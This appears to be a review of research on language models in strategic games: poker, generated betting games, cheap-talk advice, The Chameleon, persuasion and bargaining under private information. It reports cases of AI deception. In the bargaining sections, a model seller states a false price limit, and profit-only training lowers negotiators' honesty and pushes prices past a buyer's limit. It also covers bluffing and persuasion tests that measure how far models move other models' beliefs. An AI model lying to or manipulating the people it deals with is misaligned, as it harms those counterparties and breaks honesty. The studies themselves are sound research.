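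Adding GPT-5.5 to the rules improves play. Its advantage over the rules alone is 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, more than twice the standard error. The Claude models' advantages are smaller and could be due to chance.

### Games that no model has seen

Models have read a great deal about poker, so a good result may reflect memory as well as reasoning. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, avoid this problem with a program that invents two-player betting games and writes their rulebooks. One of its games has eight cards, three hidden cards per player, chances to peek at the opponent's hand and a bonus for a pair of Jacks. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 games, swapping seats on each deal. The researchers measured five properties of each game by simulation, without using the models' results:

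| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations the players can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison changes from one opponent to another |
| Private information | How much a player gains by using its own cards when planning |
| Precision | How much a slightly wrong choice costs, such as betting one step too much |

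GPT-6 Astra came first, although its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error, and Llama 3.3 70B came last by a wide margin. The gap between the top and bottom models grew with temporal contingency, from 1.8 chips per game in the lowest third of games to 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the highest. Higher stakes explain part of this increase. On the eight hardest games, the gap was 1.7 times the overall gap, but 1.35 times after the researchers adjusted for stakes.

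A fixed set of small games would have hidden much of this. The researchers solved 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action that lost no expected value against the equilibrium 99.1% of the time. The best models look alike and nearly perfect in games like these. But most of the 23 unsolved games were too large to solve on one machine, and these included the games where the models' results differed most. Full hold'em is much larger still, which may be why strong models that break even in small games lose to GTO Wizard AI.

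A model's result in a single game can also be a poor guide to its overall ability. Models' relative performance varied from game to game, and this variation was about a third as large as the overall differences between models. Still, results from all 50 games together predicted the models' ranking on ten new games with a correlation of 0.96.

A language model rated the reasoning in 9,778 written explanations of moves. More reasoning about planning or private information went with higher winnings in games where those things mattered more, but the same was not true of reasoning about the opponent. Models had little chance to learn about their opponents, because each match lasted one deal and the models remembered nothing from earlier ones. When the researchers gave models the exact strategy of a programmed opponent, the models won 0.72 more chips per game than when the strategy was hidden.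 In five solved games, GPT-5.4 exploited the known strategies about as well as possible.

### Choosing at random

Shadarevian and colleagues took decisions from the solved games where the equilibrium strategy is mixed, and gave each model the same prompt ten times for each decision. The strongest models nearly always chose the action that the equilibrium uses more often, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer between repeats in only 9% of these decisions. Weaker models were more likely to settle on the less frequent action.

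The researchers measured the total variation distance between each model's answers and the equilibrium mix, after allowing for chance variation in ten answers. If the equilibrium strategy is to bet 80% of the time and a model always bets, the distance is 0.2 before that allowance. GPT-5.4 came closest, at 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from correct mixing. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.19 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.39. Some of Google's models scored badly partly because the researchers ran them with a fixed random seed, which made the models repeat the same answer.

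The models were told to win as many chips as possible on average, which gave them little reason to randomise. As in rock, paper, scissors, randomising gains nothing against an equilibrium opponent, and Provost and colleagues told their models that the opponent was trying to approximate an equilibrium. The prompts in *PokerSkill* come closer to telling a model to randomise, since they give the frequency of each action for a given starting hand. But chips won from an opponent who does not adapt can't show whether the model followed those frequencies.

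Models stood to lose little by randomising poorly in the small games. If a model played all its other decisions at equilibrium, a perfect opponent could exploit its poor randomising to win about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 from the weakest models. The losses may be greater in hold'em. When responding to an opening bet, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an attentive opponent would know that a re-raise meant a very strong hand. Provost and colleagues think such models are probably very exploitable, but could not test this because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents.

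### Deception or correct play

A regret-minimisation program bluffs without being told to mislead anyone and without any representation of what its opponent believes. Its bluffs come from adding up the results of different actions. A bluff by a language model is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a tendency to deceive, because it may be the best move in a game whose rules allow bluffing.

Saba Imran had six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, play 53 games of Coup. In this card game, players claim to hold characters with special powers, and others can challenge the claim. All six models bluffed. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro faced an assassination that only a character called the Contessa could block. It claimed to have the Contessa when it did not, reasoning that it would lose one card whether it did nothing or was caught bluffing, so a bluff could only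 help.

The model made a false claim to mislead, but in Coup such a claim is a legal move that every player expects. Its calculation may also have been wrong. Under the usual rules, a player caught in this bluff loses a second card because the assassination also succeeds. The model's prompt did not include this rule.

Even a correct bluff can lose chips. One of the simplest games in *GENSTRAT* has three cards, and both players know who holds the Queen. In equilibrium, a player betting against the Queen always bets the King and bluffs with the Jack nine times in 13. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked this out. But GPT-6 Astra wrongly assumed that its opponent would sometimes fold. It lost six chips per bluff against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time with the Queen. GPT-5.4 folded its Queens, which happened to be right because its opponents almost never bluffed. GPT-6 Astra finished this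 game well below average, though it ranked first overall.

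## Telling and withholding when interests conflict

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked, unlike a poker bluff, which loses chips if it fails. The receiver can believe such messages if the sender wants the same thing, but should ignore them if the sender wants the opposite. In most advice, the two sides' interests only partly match. A roofer who inspects a damaged roof, for example, wants the customer to fix the damage, but would also like to sell slightly more work than the roof needs.

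### Why only vague messages are credible

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser like this can communicate. In the standard example of their model, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1, called the state, with all values equally likely. Here the state is the share of the roof that is damaged. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action, here the share of the roof to replace. The customer wants to replace exactly the damaged share. The roofer wants to replace that share plus a fixed bias, b, which both know. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal.

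With a bias of 0.12, a roofer who found damage of 0.50 would report 0.62 if the customer believed every figure. A customer who expected this would subtract 0.12, and the roofer would then do better by adding 0.24. Exact figures therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the roofer says only whether the damage is small or large, and the customer replaces the average share of the roof that needs replacing in such cases. The roofer could then exaggerate only by moving the customer from a small job to a much bigger one, which may be more than the roofer wants.

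To find where the line between small and large must fall, let t be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, with lengths L below it and M above it. The customer's best action is the midpoint of the interval the roofer names, so it is either t − L/2 or t + M/2. A roofer who finds damage of exactly t must be indifferent between the two. If he preferred the higher action, a roofer who found slightly less damage would prefer it too, and would claim to be in the upper interval. The boundary roofer's ideal, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

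t + b = ½ × [(t − L/2) + (t + M/2)] = t + (M − L)/4

M = L + 4b

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.48 when the bias is 0.12. If there are two intervals and the shorter has length L, then L + (L + 0.48) = 1, so L is 0.26. The intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the customer replaces 0.13 or 0.63 of the roof. A roofer who finds damage of 0.26 wants to replace 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. One who finds 0.20 wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so he truthfully reports small damage. A third interval would not fit, because the upper two would have lengths of at least 0.48 and 0.96, which add up to more than 1.

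A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, but a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which means the roofer can't communicate anything. An equilibrium with no communication, called babbling, also exists at every smaller bias, because the roofer has no reason to choose one message over another if the customer ignores them all.

Both the customer and the roofer do worse when the roofer's reports are vague. With two intervals, the average loss is 0.035 for the customer and 0.050 for the roofer. If the roofer reported exact figures and the customer acted on them, the customer would lose nothing and the roofer would lose only 0.014. The roofer would therefore gain from a binding promise to tell the truth, but can't make one in cheap talk.

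### How much people reveal

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested the theory on students. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message to the receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver wanted to match the number, while the sender wanted a higher action. No two people played each other twice. The table compares the observed correlations with those in the most informative equilibrium.

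| How much higher the sender wanted the action | Number and message, equilibrium | Number and message, observed | Number and action, equilibrium | Number and action, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

People revealed less as their interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But in the last three rows their messages revealed more than any equilibrium allows, a pattern called over-revelation. In the last row, receivers relied on messages they should have ignored, and earned 65.8 points a round, compared with 71.6 in equilibrium. Senders earned 36.9 instead of 29.5. Play did not clearly move towards equilibrium even after 31 rounds of practice.

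In many such experiments, senders add some amount to the true number. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, suspected that this happened because senders could only send numbers, which makes it hard to be vague. But letting some senders write freely did not reduce over-revelation. Receivers' actions followed the true number more closely with free text (a correlation of 0.64) than with numeric messages (0.47).

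People might over-reveal because they dislike lying, or because of what they expect the other player to do. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) separated these explanations by having teammates exchange opinions on how to play, which showed what they believed about their opponents. Most truthful messages about hidden information were best responses to those beliefs. People's honesty in a separate task without an opponent barely predicted their honesty in the games. The game's difficulty may matter too. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, found that people played closer to equilibrium with three states instead of five.

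### How much models reveal

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the roofer's position, using prompts that left out the story about the roof. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B answered without reasoning first. The other four, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, were reasoning models. Each prompt gave the state, the bias and the sender's goal, and asked for one short message. Two of the three main versions of the prompt also gave the receiver's goal, but the version that stressed honesty did not. Including follow-up tests, the researchers collected 39,569 messages.

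The models announced single numbers rather than intervals, typically the state plus their bias, such as 0.62 for a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the announced numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. A receiver who knows the sender does this can subtract the bias and recover the state, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing.

To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about which bin contained the state was removed by each message, and called this share normalised information. A message that identifies the bin scores 1 and an irrelevant one scores 0. A message that reveals only which half of the range contains the state removes one of the 4.3 bits of uncertainty, so it scores 0.23.

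| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last column leaves out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its answers. Like people, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but always far more than equilibrium allows. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, or that honesty was important, barely changed how much they revealed.

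A sender who adds the bias once responds correctly to a receiver who believes every message, much like a level 1 player in the guessing game. The models may have expected such a receiver, since the prompts did not say that the receiver knew the bias. Adding the bias can even be part of an equilibrium. *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission* shows that when the sender may be honest or the receiver may be naive, equilibrium messages are "inflated but detailed", as the models' messages were.

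### A decoder that hid the models' ability

The researchers then told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. An error in their first analysis made it seem that even GPT-5.5 could not use this hint.

The amount of information in a message was calculated using a decoder, a program that estimated the state from the message. It took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line relating those numbers to the states. This worked while the messages were bare numbers, but after the hint, GPT-5.5 mixed several formats. The decoder read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and treated both as points on the same scale.

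At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave a correct interval in 80% of its messages, with boundaries to six decimal places. The decoder still detected only two intervals and produced an information score of 0.17. When the researchers decoded each message format separately, they found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

Scoring the text of the messages directly revealed the mistake, and the paper now also reports a measure that needs no decoder: the share of messages that name an equilibrium interval containing the true state. The main test had used a different decoder, which failed because it converted each message into a numerical summary of its meaning. Such summaries do not preserve the value of a number like 0.0592, so messages that revealed nearly everything looked like babbling.

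The reasoning models differed from the others on the direct measure. In a control test, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was too high by two, so no equilibrium was possible at any bias they used. The ranges below cover the four positive biases.

| Model | Correct interval, given the right number | Correct interval, given an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
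| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four models without reasoning | Under 1% | Under 1% |

When given an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored it and gave the true intervals, so it must have worked out or remembered how many there should be. GPT-5.5 often used the impossible number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". Its success with the right number may therefore show only that it can fill in the boundaries for whatever number it is given.

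### Ability or inclination

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can play the equilibrium strategy but tend not to. Without a hint, none of the models ever adopted it. They appeared to understand the game, since when asked for the receiver's ideal action and their own, they gave both correctly in 41 of 45 cases.

But the hint may have supplied the step that the models were missing. A sender has to realise that the receiver will discount an inflated number, that inflating it further won't help, and that only intervals can be believed. The hint revealed that the answer consists of intervals and how many there are, leaving only the boundaries to calculate. The formula for those is standard, and the researchers think it was very likely in the models' training data. The questions about ideal actions don't test the missing step either, since they only require adding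 the bias to the state. The results show that reasoning models can finish the calculation when told what form the answer takes, but not that they would have found that form by themselves and chose not to use it.

The equilibrium strategy also would not have helped the models. The researchers fitted the decoder to each model's own messages, so the decoder would have adjusted to any change in how the model reported. In effect, they scored each model as if it had publicly committed to its way of reporting, and in this game a sender who can commit should reveal everything. With a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.014 if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it uses the equilibrium intervals. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

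The models' prompts did not describe this receiver, so knowledge of the scoring can't explain why the models revealed the state. Asking each model what action it expected the receiver to take would show more about its reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

### Giving away the secret word

In the game The Chameleon, being vague helps a player, but only up to a point. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play it in groups of four. All four players see the same list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is secret, but not which player is the chameleon, the one who doesn't know the word. Each player in turn says one word as a clue, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote is wrong, and can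 still win after a correct vote by guessing the secret word.

The three informed players have to show each other that they know the word without revealing it to the chameleon. If the secret word is "lion", the clue "mane" shows that a player knows the word but gives it away, while "animal" keeps the secret but could come from anybody. A better clue rules out some words and leaves the others equally plausible. A chameleon who tries to give such a clue risks ruling out the secret word. Karabag and colleagues proved that when the informed players agree in advance on a strategy of this kind, their chance of winning in a game with N players can be on the order of log(N)/N. If the clues are nearly the same for every secret word, the chance is close to 1/N at best. If they clearly distinguish every word from the others, the chance shrinks exponentially as N grows.

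The researchers ran 100 games for each model, always with GPT-5 as the chameleon:

| Model playing the informed players | They win | They identify the chameleon | The identified chameleon guesses the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 35% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 29% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3% | 45% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64% | 100% |

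The informed players would have won 23% of the time by giving clues unrelated to the secret word and always voting for the first player. That player is the chameleon one time in four, and a chameleon with no useful clues guesses wrong 15 times in 16. Random voting would do equally well, so the players wouldn't need to coordinate their votes. Clear clues help the informed players identify the chameleon but also help the chameleon guess the word. GPT-5 identified the chameleon most often but never kept the word secret.

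In a longer version of the study, Karabag and colleagues told the informed players how much to conceal, but even the most extreme instruction barely changed those players' results. The researchers also found a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponded to how much they were told to conceal. Steering the activity further in that direction made the chameleon guess the word less often and the informed players win more often.

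The researchers suggest that models understand how to conceal information but fail to judge how much their words reveal to others. The steering result fits this explanation, but it would also occur if steering just made the clues vaguer, because a model can benefit from saying less without understanding what the chameleon can infer. The experiment does show that these models, the newest of them from August 2025, revealed too much even when doing so lost them the game.

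### Committing to a disclosure rule

In Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender publicly commits to a binding disclosure rule before learning the state of the world. The rule gives the probability of sending each message in each state.

The standard example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) reduces the prosecutor's choice to one number, the probability z of calling an innocent defendant guilty. Guilty defendants are always called guilty. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. When the prosecutor says "guilty", Bayes' rule gives a probability of

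0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7z),

which is at least 1/2 as long as z is no more than 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the judge convicts all the guilty defendants and three sevenths of the innocent ones, or 60% of the total. Complete honesty would lead to convictions in only 30% of cases. Without commitment, the prosecutor would call everyone guilty, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone.

The judge isn't fooled, since their belief that the defendant is guilty is 1/2 after "guilty" and 0 after "innocent", which still averages to 30% over all cases. The prosecutor gains by making the judge just confident enough to convict in as many cases as possible. This works only if the judge can trust the rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender commits to running one test and publishing its result, but can secretly run more tests and hide unfavourable results. This sender can't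 always do as well as one whose commitment covers every test.

In laboratory experiments, people understood much of this. Frechette (2017) reported that senders learned to exploit commitment and gave more information to receivers who demanded more. But senders revealed too much only when their messages could be verified, and revealed too little when they could not be.

Some models can reproduce the theory's predictions. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models in 62 settings with known solutions. Only two, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the theory closely enough for the researchers to use them in the rest of the study.

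*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested persuasion in ordinary language. A sender model tried to make a receiver model, Llama 3.1 8B, agree more strongly with claims from debates and online discussions. Agreement was measured on a scale from 1 to 7. After a single message, DeepSeek-R1 raised agreement by an average of 0.23 points and GPT-4o by 0.06. After three rounds, their gains were 1.27 and 0.62, while three small senders gained between 0.23 and 0.42. Reinforcement learning raised the three-round gain of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.21 to 0.38.

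Cheng and You base their test on Bayesian persuasion but leave out the sender's commitment. The sender had access to the state when it wrote its message, and the receiver had no binding rule for interpreting it. The scores therefore measure how far a model can move a particular receiver, and receivers differed greatly. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral 7B by an average of 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. Since the sender and the claims were the same, the difference must come mostly from how easily each receiver is persuaded.

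## Bargaining when each side has private information

A seller's reservation price is the lowest price they will accept, and a buyer's is the highest they will pay. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1 and the buyer could get elsewhere for $2. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $1 to divide. At $1.50 they split it equally, gaining 50 cents each. That price is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains.

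Knowing the other side's limit should help a negotiator get a better price. A seller who knows that the buyer will pay up to $2 can ask for $1.95 and refuse to move, because the buyer still does better by accepting than by walking away. Without knowing the limit, the seller would risk losing the sale by asking for that much. Economic models from the 1980s predict that if only one side knows both limits, that side will capture most of the gain from the trade.

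### Why some good deals fail

When both limits are private, each side has a reason to misstate its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some beneficial deals must then fail if the range of the seller's possible values overlaps with the range of the buyer's. In that case, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two sides trade exactly when the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone takes part despite expecting to lose. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describes the overlap condition as uncertainty about the gains from trade.

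Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the two prices are

seller's price = ⅔ × seller's value + 1/4

buyer's price = ⅔ × buyer's value + 1/12.

A seller with a value of 0.40 asks for 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.60 offers 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.20. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case, and this one achieves 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

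The problem disappears if even the most demanding seller would accept less than the stingiest buyer would pay, because a fixed price between those two amounts is always acceptable to both sides.

### Knowing more and earning less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran an experiment of this easier kind. For rice, one of ten cheap goods, they drew the seller's limit at random between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so both sides could always accept $2.10. They tested five models, with the same model playing buyer and seller. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of their two prices. Otherwise, they earned nothing.

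Each model played 80 negotiations in each of four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit was told the range that limit came from. Every model reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every condition. When both agents knew both limits, they split the gain about evenly, with buyers getting between 50% and 56%.

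When only one agent knew both limits, that agent got the smaller share of the available gain, whichever model was playing. The table shows an agent's share when only that agent knew the other's limit and when neither did.

| Model | Seller, not knowing | Seller, knowing | Buyer, not knowing | Buyer, knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 28.7% | 52.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 28.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
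| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 34.5% |

Sellers did 15 to 19 percentage points worse when they learned the other side's limit, and buyers did 6 to 21 points worse. The other agent's instructions were almost the same with or without this information, so the informed agents would probably have done better by ignoring what they knew.

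Uninformed agents finished ahead because they opened with more extreme offers. Suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $1.60 and the buyer's is $2.60. Going by the averages across all five models, when both agents knew both limits, the buyer would open at about $1.72 and finish at $2.08. A buyer who didn't know the seller's limit would open at about $1.31, below anything the seller could accept, and finish at $1.96. About two thirds of uninformed buyers' opening offers and 71% of uninformed sellers' were beyond the other side's true limit, compared with 5 to 7% when both agents knew both limits. Uninformed agents opened near the most favourable end of the range they had been given. They then made larger concessions than informed agents did, but not large enough to erase the advantage of their opening offers.

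Informed agents, by contrast, opened slightly less aggressively against an uninformed opponent than against an informed one, and conceded more. In the rice example, an informed seller would finish at about $1.92 against an uninformed buyer and $2.05 against an informed one. The researchers suggest that ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position, and that agents settled for a good deal when they knew one was available.

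Persuasive talk explains only part of the result. When GPT-5.2 agents could exchange prices but not messages, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half and the uninformed seller's hardly changed. The researchers did not find the effect in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model run without reasoning.

### Honesty and credulity

GPT-5.2 also judged each conversation. It was shown both true limits and rated the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 a misleading claim, 2 withholding information without misleading, and 4 helping the other side against the agent's own interest. For credulity, 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically, and higher scores meant more trust.

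Informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, and uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller wrote that it could not go below $2.30 when its limit was $1.32, and the judge gave it 0 for honesty. But on average, misleading the other side did not get informed agents a good price, and the agents that the judge found too trusting did better.

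The researchers had a second model, GLM 5.2, rescore all the negotiations. The two judges' scores ranked 16 experiments by average honesty in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.979. Their scores were less consistent on the line between misleading and lying. In a sample of 640 negotiations, about 3% of GPT-5.2's seller ratings were the lowest score, compared with 13% of GLM 5.2's and 25% of Claude Fable 5's.

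One of the researchers also rated 20 negotiations without seeing the model judges' scores. The researcher's score matched GPT-5.2's 27% of the time and Claude Fable 5's 56% of the time. Agreement is probably higher in ordinary cases, because the judges had disagreed on 15 of the 20. The researcher's scores were lower than GPT-5.2's on average, so the finding of low honesty seems reliable. The finding of credulity is weaker, because GLM 5.2 scored uninformed buyers slightly below 2 for three of the five models.

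### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B using two reinforcement learning algorithms. They rewarded the model only for how much of the available gain it earned, not for honesty.

Training the buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. Training the seller moved the price in its favour by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average price ended up above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on its deals. This seller also closed far fewer deals than before. When one model learned both roles by playing itself, prices shifted in the seller's favour and some gains were lost when deals failed. In one condition, the total gain fell from 90% to 83% of what was available.

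Part of the fall in honesty may reflect higher prices more than changes in wording. In a sale of salt, the untrained seller offered "a fair price" and asked for $5.50, and the judge scored its honesty 2. After joint training, the seller also spoke of a fair price but asked for $7.00, which was above the buyer's limit, and scored 0. Without messages, one trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage, and the more aggressive seller closed only 2.5% of its deals in one condition, down from 63%.

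The results held for goods costing up to $10,000, but the researchers trained only this one small model, with its reasoning switched off.

### The cost of delay

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a negotiation whose equilibrium they could compute. A buyer knows whether demand for a product will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations, including variations on the main design.

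The agents agreed in 98.9% of the 2,160 main negotiations, in which each model played itself. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Sellers' opening offers help explain the delay. In equilibrium, a seller who goes first makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand would accept, so a refusal reveals low demand and the two sides settle in the next round. When the models played sellers, they instead opened with an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand. In laboratory experiments that Liang and Xu review, people bargaining with private information usually agreed with little delay.

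The prompts made waiting costly by shrinking each side's profit every round. If a side's profit shrinks by 30% a round, a profit of 100 agreed in round three is worth only 49. In their summary, Liang and Xu report that delay cost 21 to 34% of the achievable gains, depending on how patient the two sides were. In their detailed results, the loss ranges from 25 to 39% and averages 33.8%. That average also includes losses from failed deals and poorly chosen quantities, and equilibrium play would itself lose 3.6%. The loss depends heavily on the rates in the prompts, and a round between two programs takes seconds, so Liang and Xu call the experiment a stress test.

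Without the shrinking, the agents captured 95.4% of the possible gains. On average, the three companies' strongest models captured more than their weakest (98.9% against 91.0%) but took longer (3.25 rounds against 2.75), although OpenAI's strongest model took fewer rounds than its weakest. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, even though their instructions forbade it, while the strongest models never did. The two weak models that did not reason before answering accepted most of these contracts.

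### Equal splits and self-play

An equal split is a convenient benchmark, but it isn't the equilibrium of the game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used. In the rice example, two agents who always named $2.10 would be in equilibrium regardless of what each knew, since neither could gain by changing its price alone. The researchers acknowledge that their prediction about informed agents comes from models with somewhat different rules. Their results therefore don't prove that the agents departed from equilibrium. But even without a benchmark, the results show that informed agents earned less than uninformed agents in the same role.

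An equal split can also be a bad result for one side. In Liang and Xu's game, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13% of the gains in equilibrium, but the models' buyers got 40%. With the patience reversed, the buyer should get about 91% but got 71%. These agents would score better than equilibrium players on closeness to an equal split, although the patient side gave up money it could have had in both cases.

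Self-play is a more serious limitation, because a model's share depends on its opponent as well as on its own skill. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91% of the gains against Qwen3-Max sellers but 61% against Gemini 3 Pro sellers. GPT-5.2 buyers got 38% against GPT-5.2 sellers and an average of 55% against the other two companies' best models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested each of their five models only against itself. Their informed Claude sellers may have done badly partly because uninformed Claude buyers are stubborn, and might do better against another company's model.

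### Who should be told what

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from late 2025 and 2026 and found settings where having more information does help. In one, either the buyer or the seller made a single offer, and the other accepted or rejected it. When the seller made the offer, sellers of all ten models earned more if they alone knew both sides' price limits than if both sides knew only that a profitable deal existed. When the buyer made the offer, the same knowledge did not raise sellers' earnings for nine of the ten models, and sometimes lowered them. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the seller's knowledge, because the buyer also no longer knew that a deal was possible. A second test avoided this problem by using an auction in which buyers and sellers each named one price. Giving exact values to only one side increased that side's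 share for all four models tested.

A well-informed agent may benefit when it can make a single firm offer, but not when several rounds of bargaining lead it to concede.

The main experiments varied how much the agents knew. With partial information, agents learned only the order of the other side's preferences, or whether a profitable deal existed. With full information, they learned the exact values.

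| Setting | Model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of two goods, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of two goods, share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Haggling over one price, balance score | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
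| Haggling over one price, balance score | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The balance score is 1 for an equal split, 0.36 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 for no deal. Grok 4.7's score fell entirely because of lopsided deals, since its agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%.

In the auctions, knowing each other's exact values made agents greedier. With this full information, sellers of every model set their asking prices further above their costs. Greed can block a trade that would benefit both sides, as when a seller with a cost of 20 asks for 70 and a buyer who values the good at 80 offers only 30. Pairs of different models also did worse with full information, so self-play doesn't explain the result. Full information was more useful when good trades were harder to find. In exchanges of ten goods instead of two, it raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

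### Trusted intermediaries

Giving exact values only to a third party is one way to use them without making the negotiators greedy. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in exchanges of two goods. A third copy of the model proposed a trade to maximise the total gains, and the two sides could only accept or reject it. This mediator achieved nearly all the possible gains with exact values, but direct negotiation did better with less information because the two sides could learn from each other's offers.

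People have a similar reason to withhold information from each other. A buyer who needs a web domain by Friday won't mention the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, mentioning the deadline is safer and may help them arrange a quicker transfer. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this idea with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional domain. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, based on how good the final agreement was for them.

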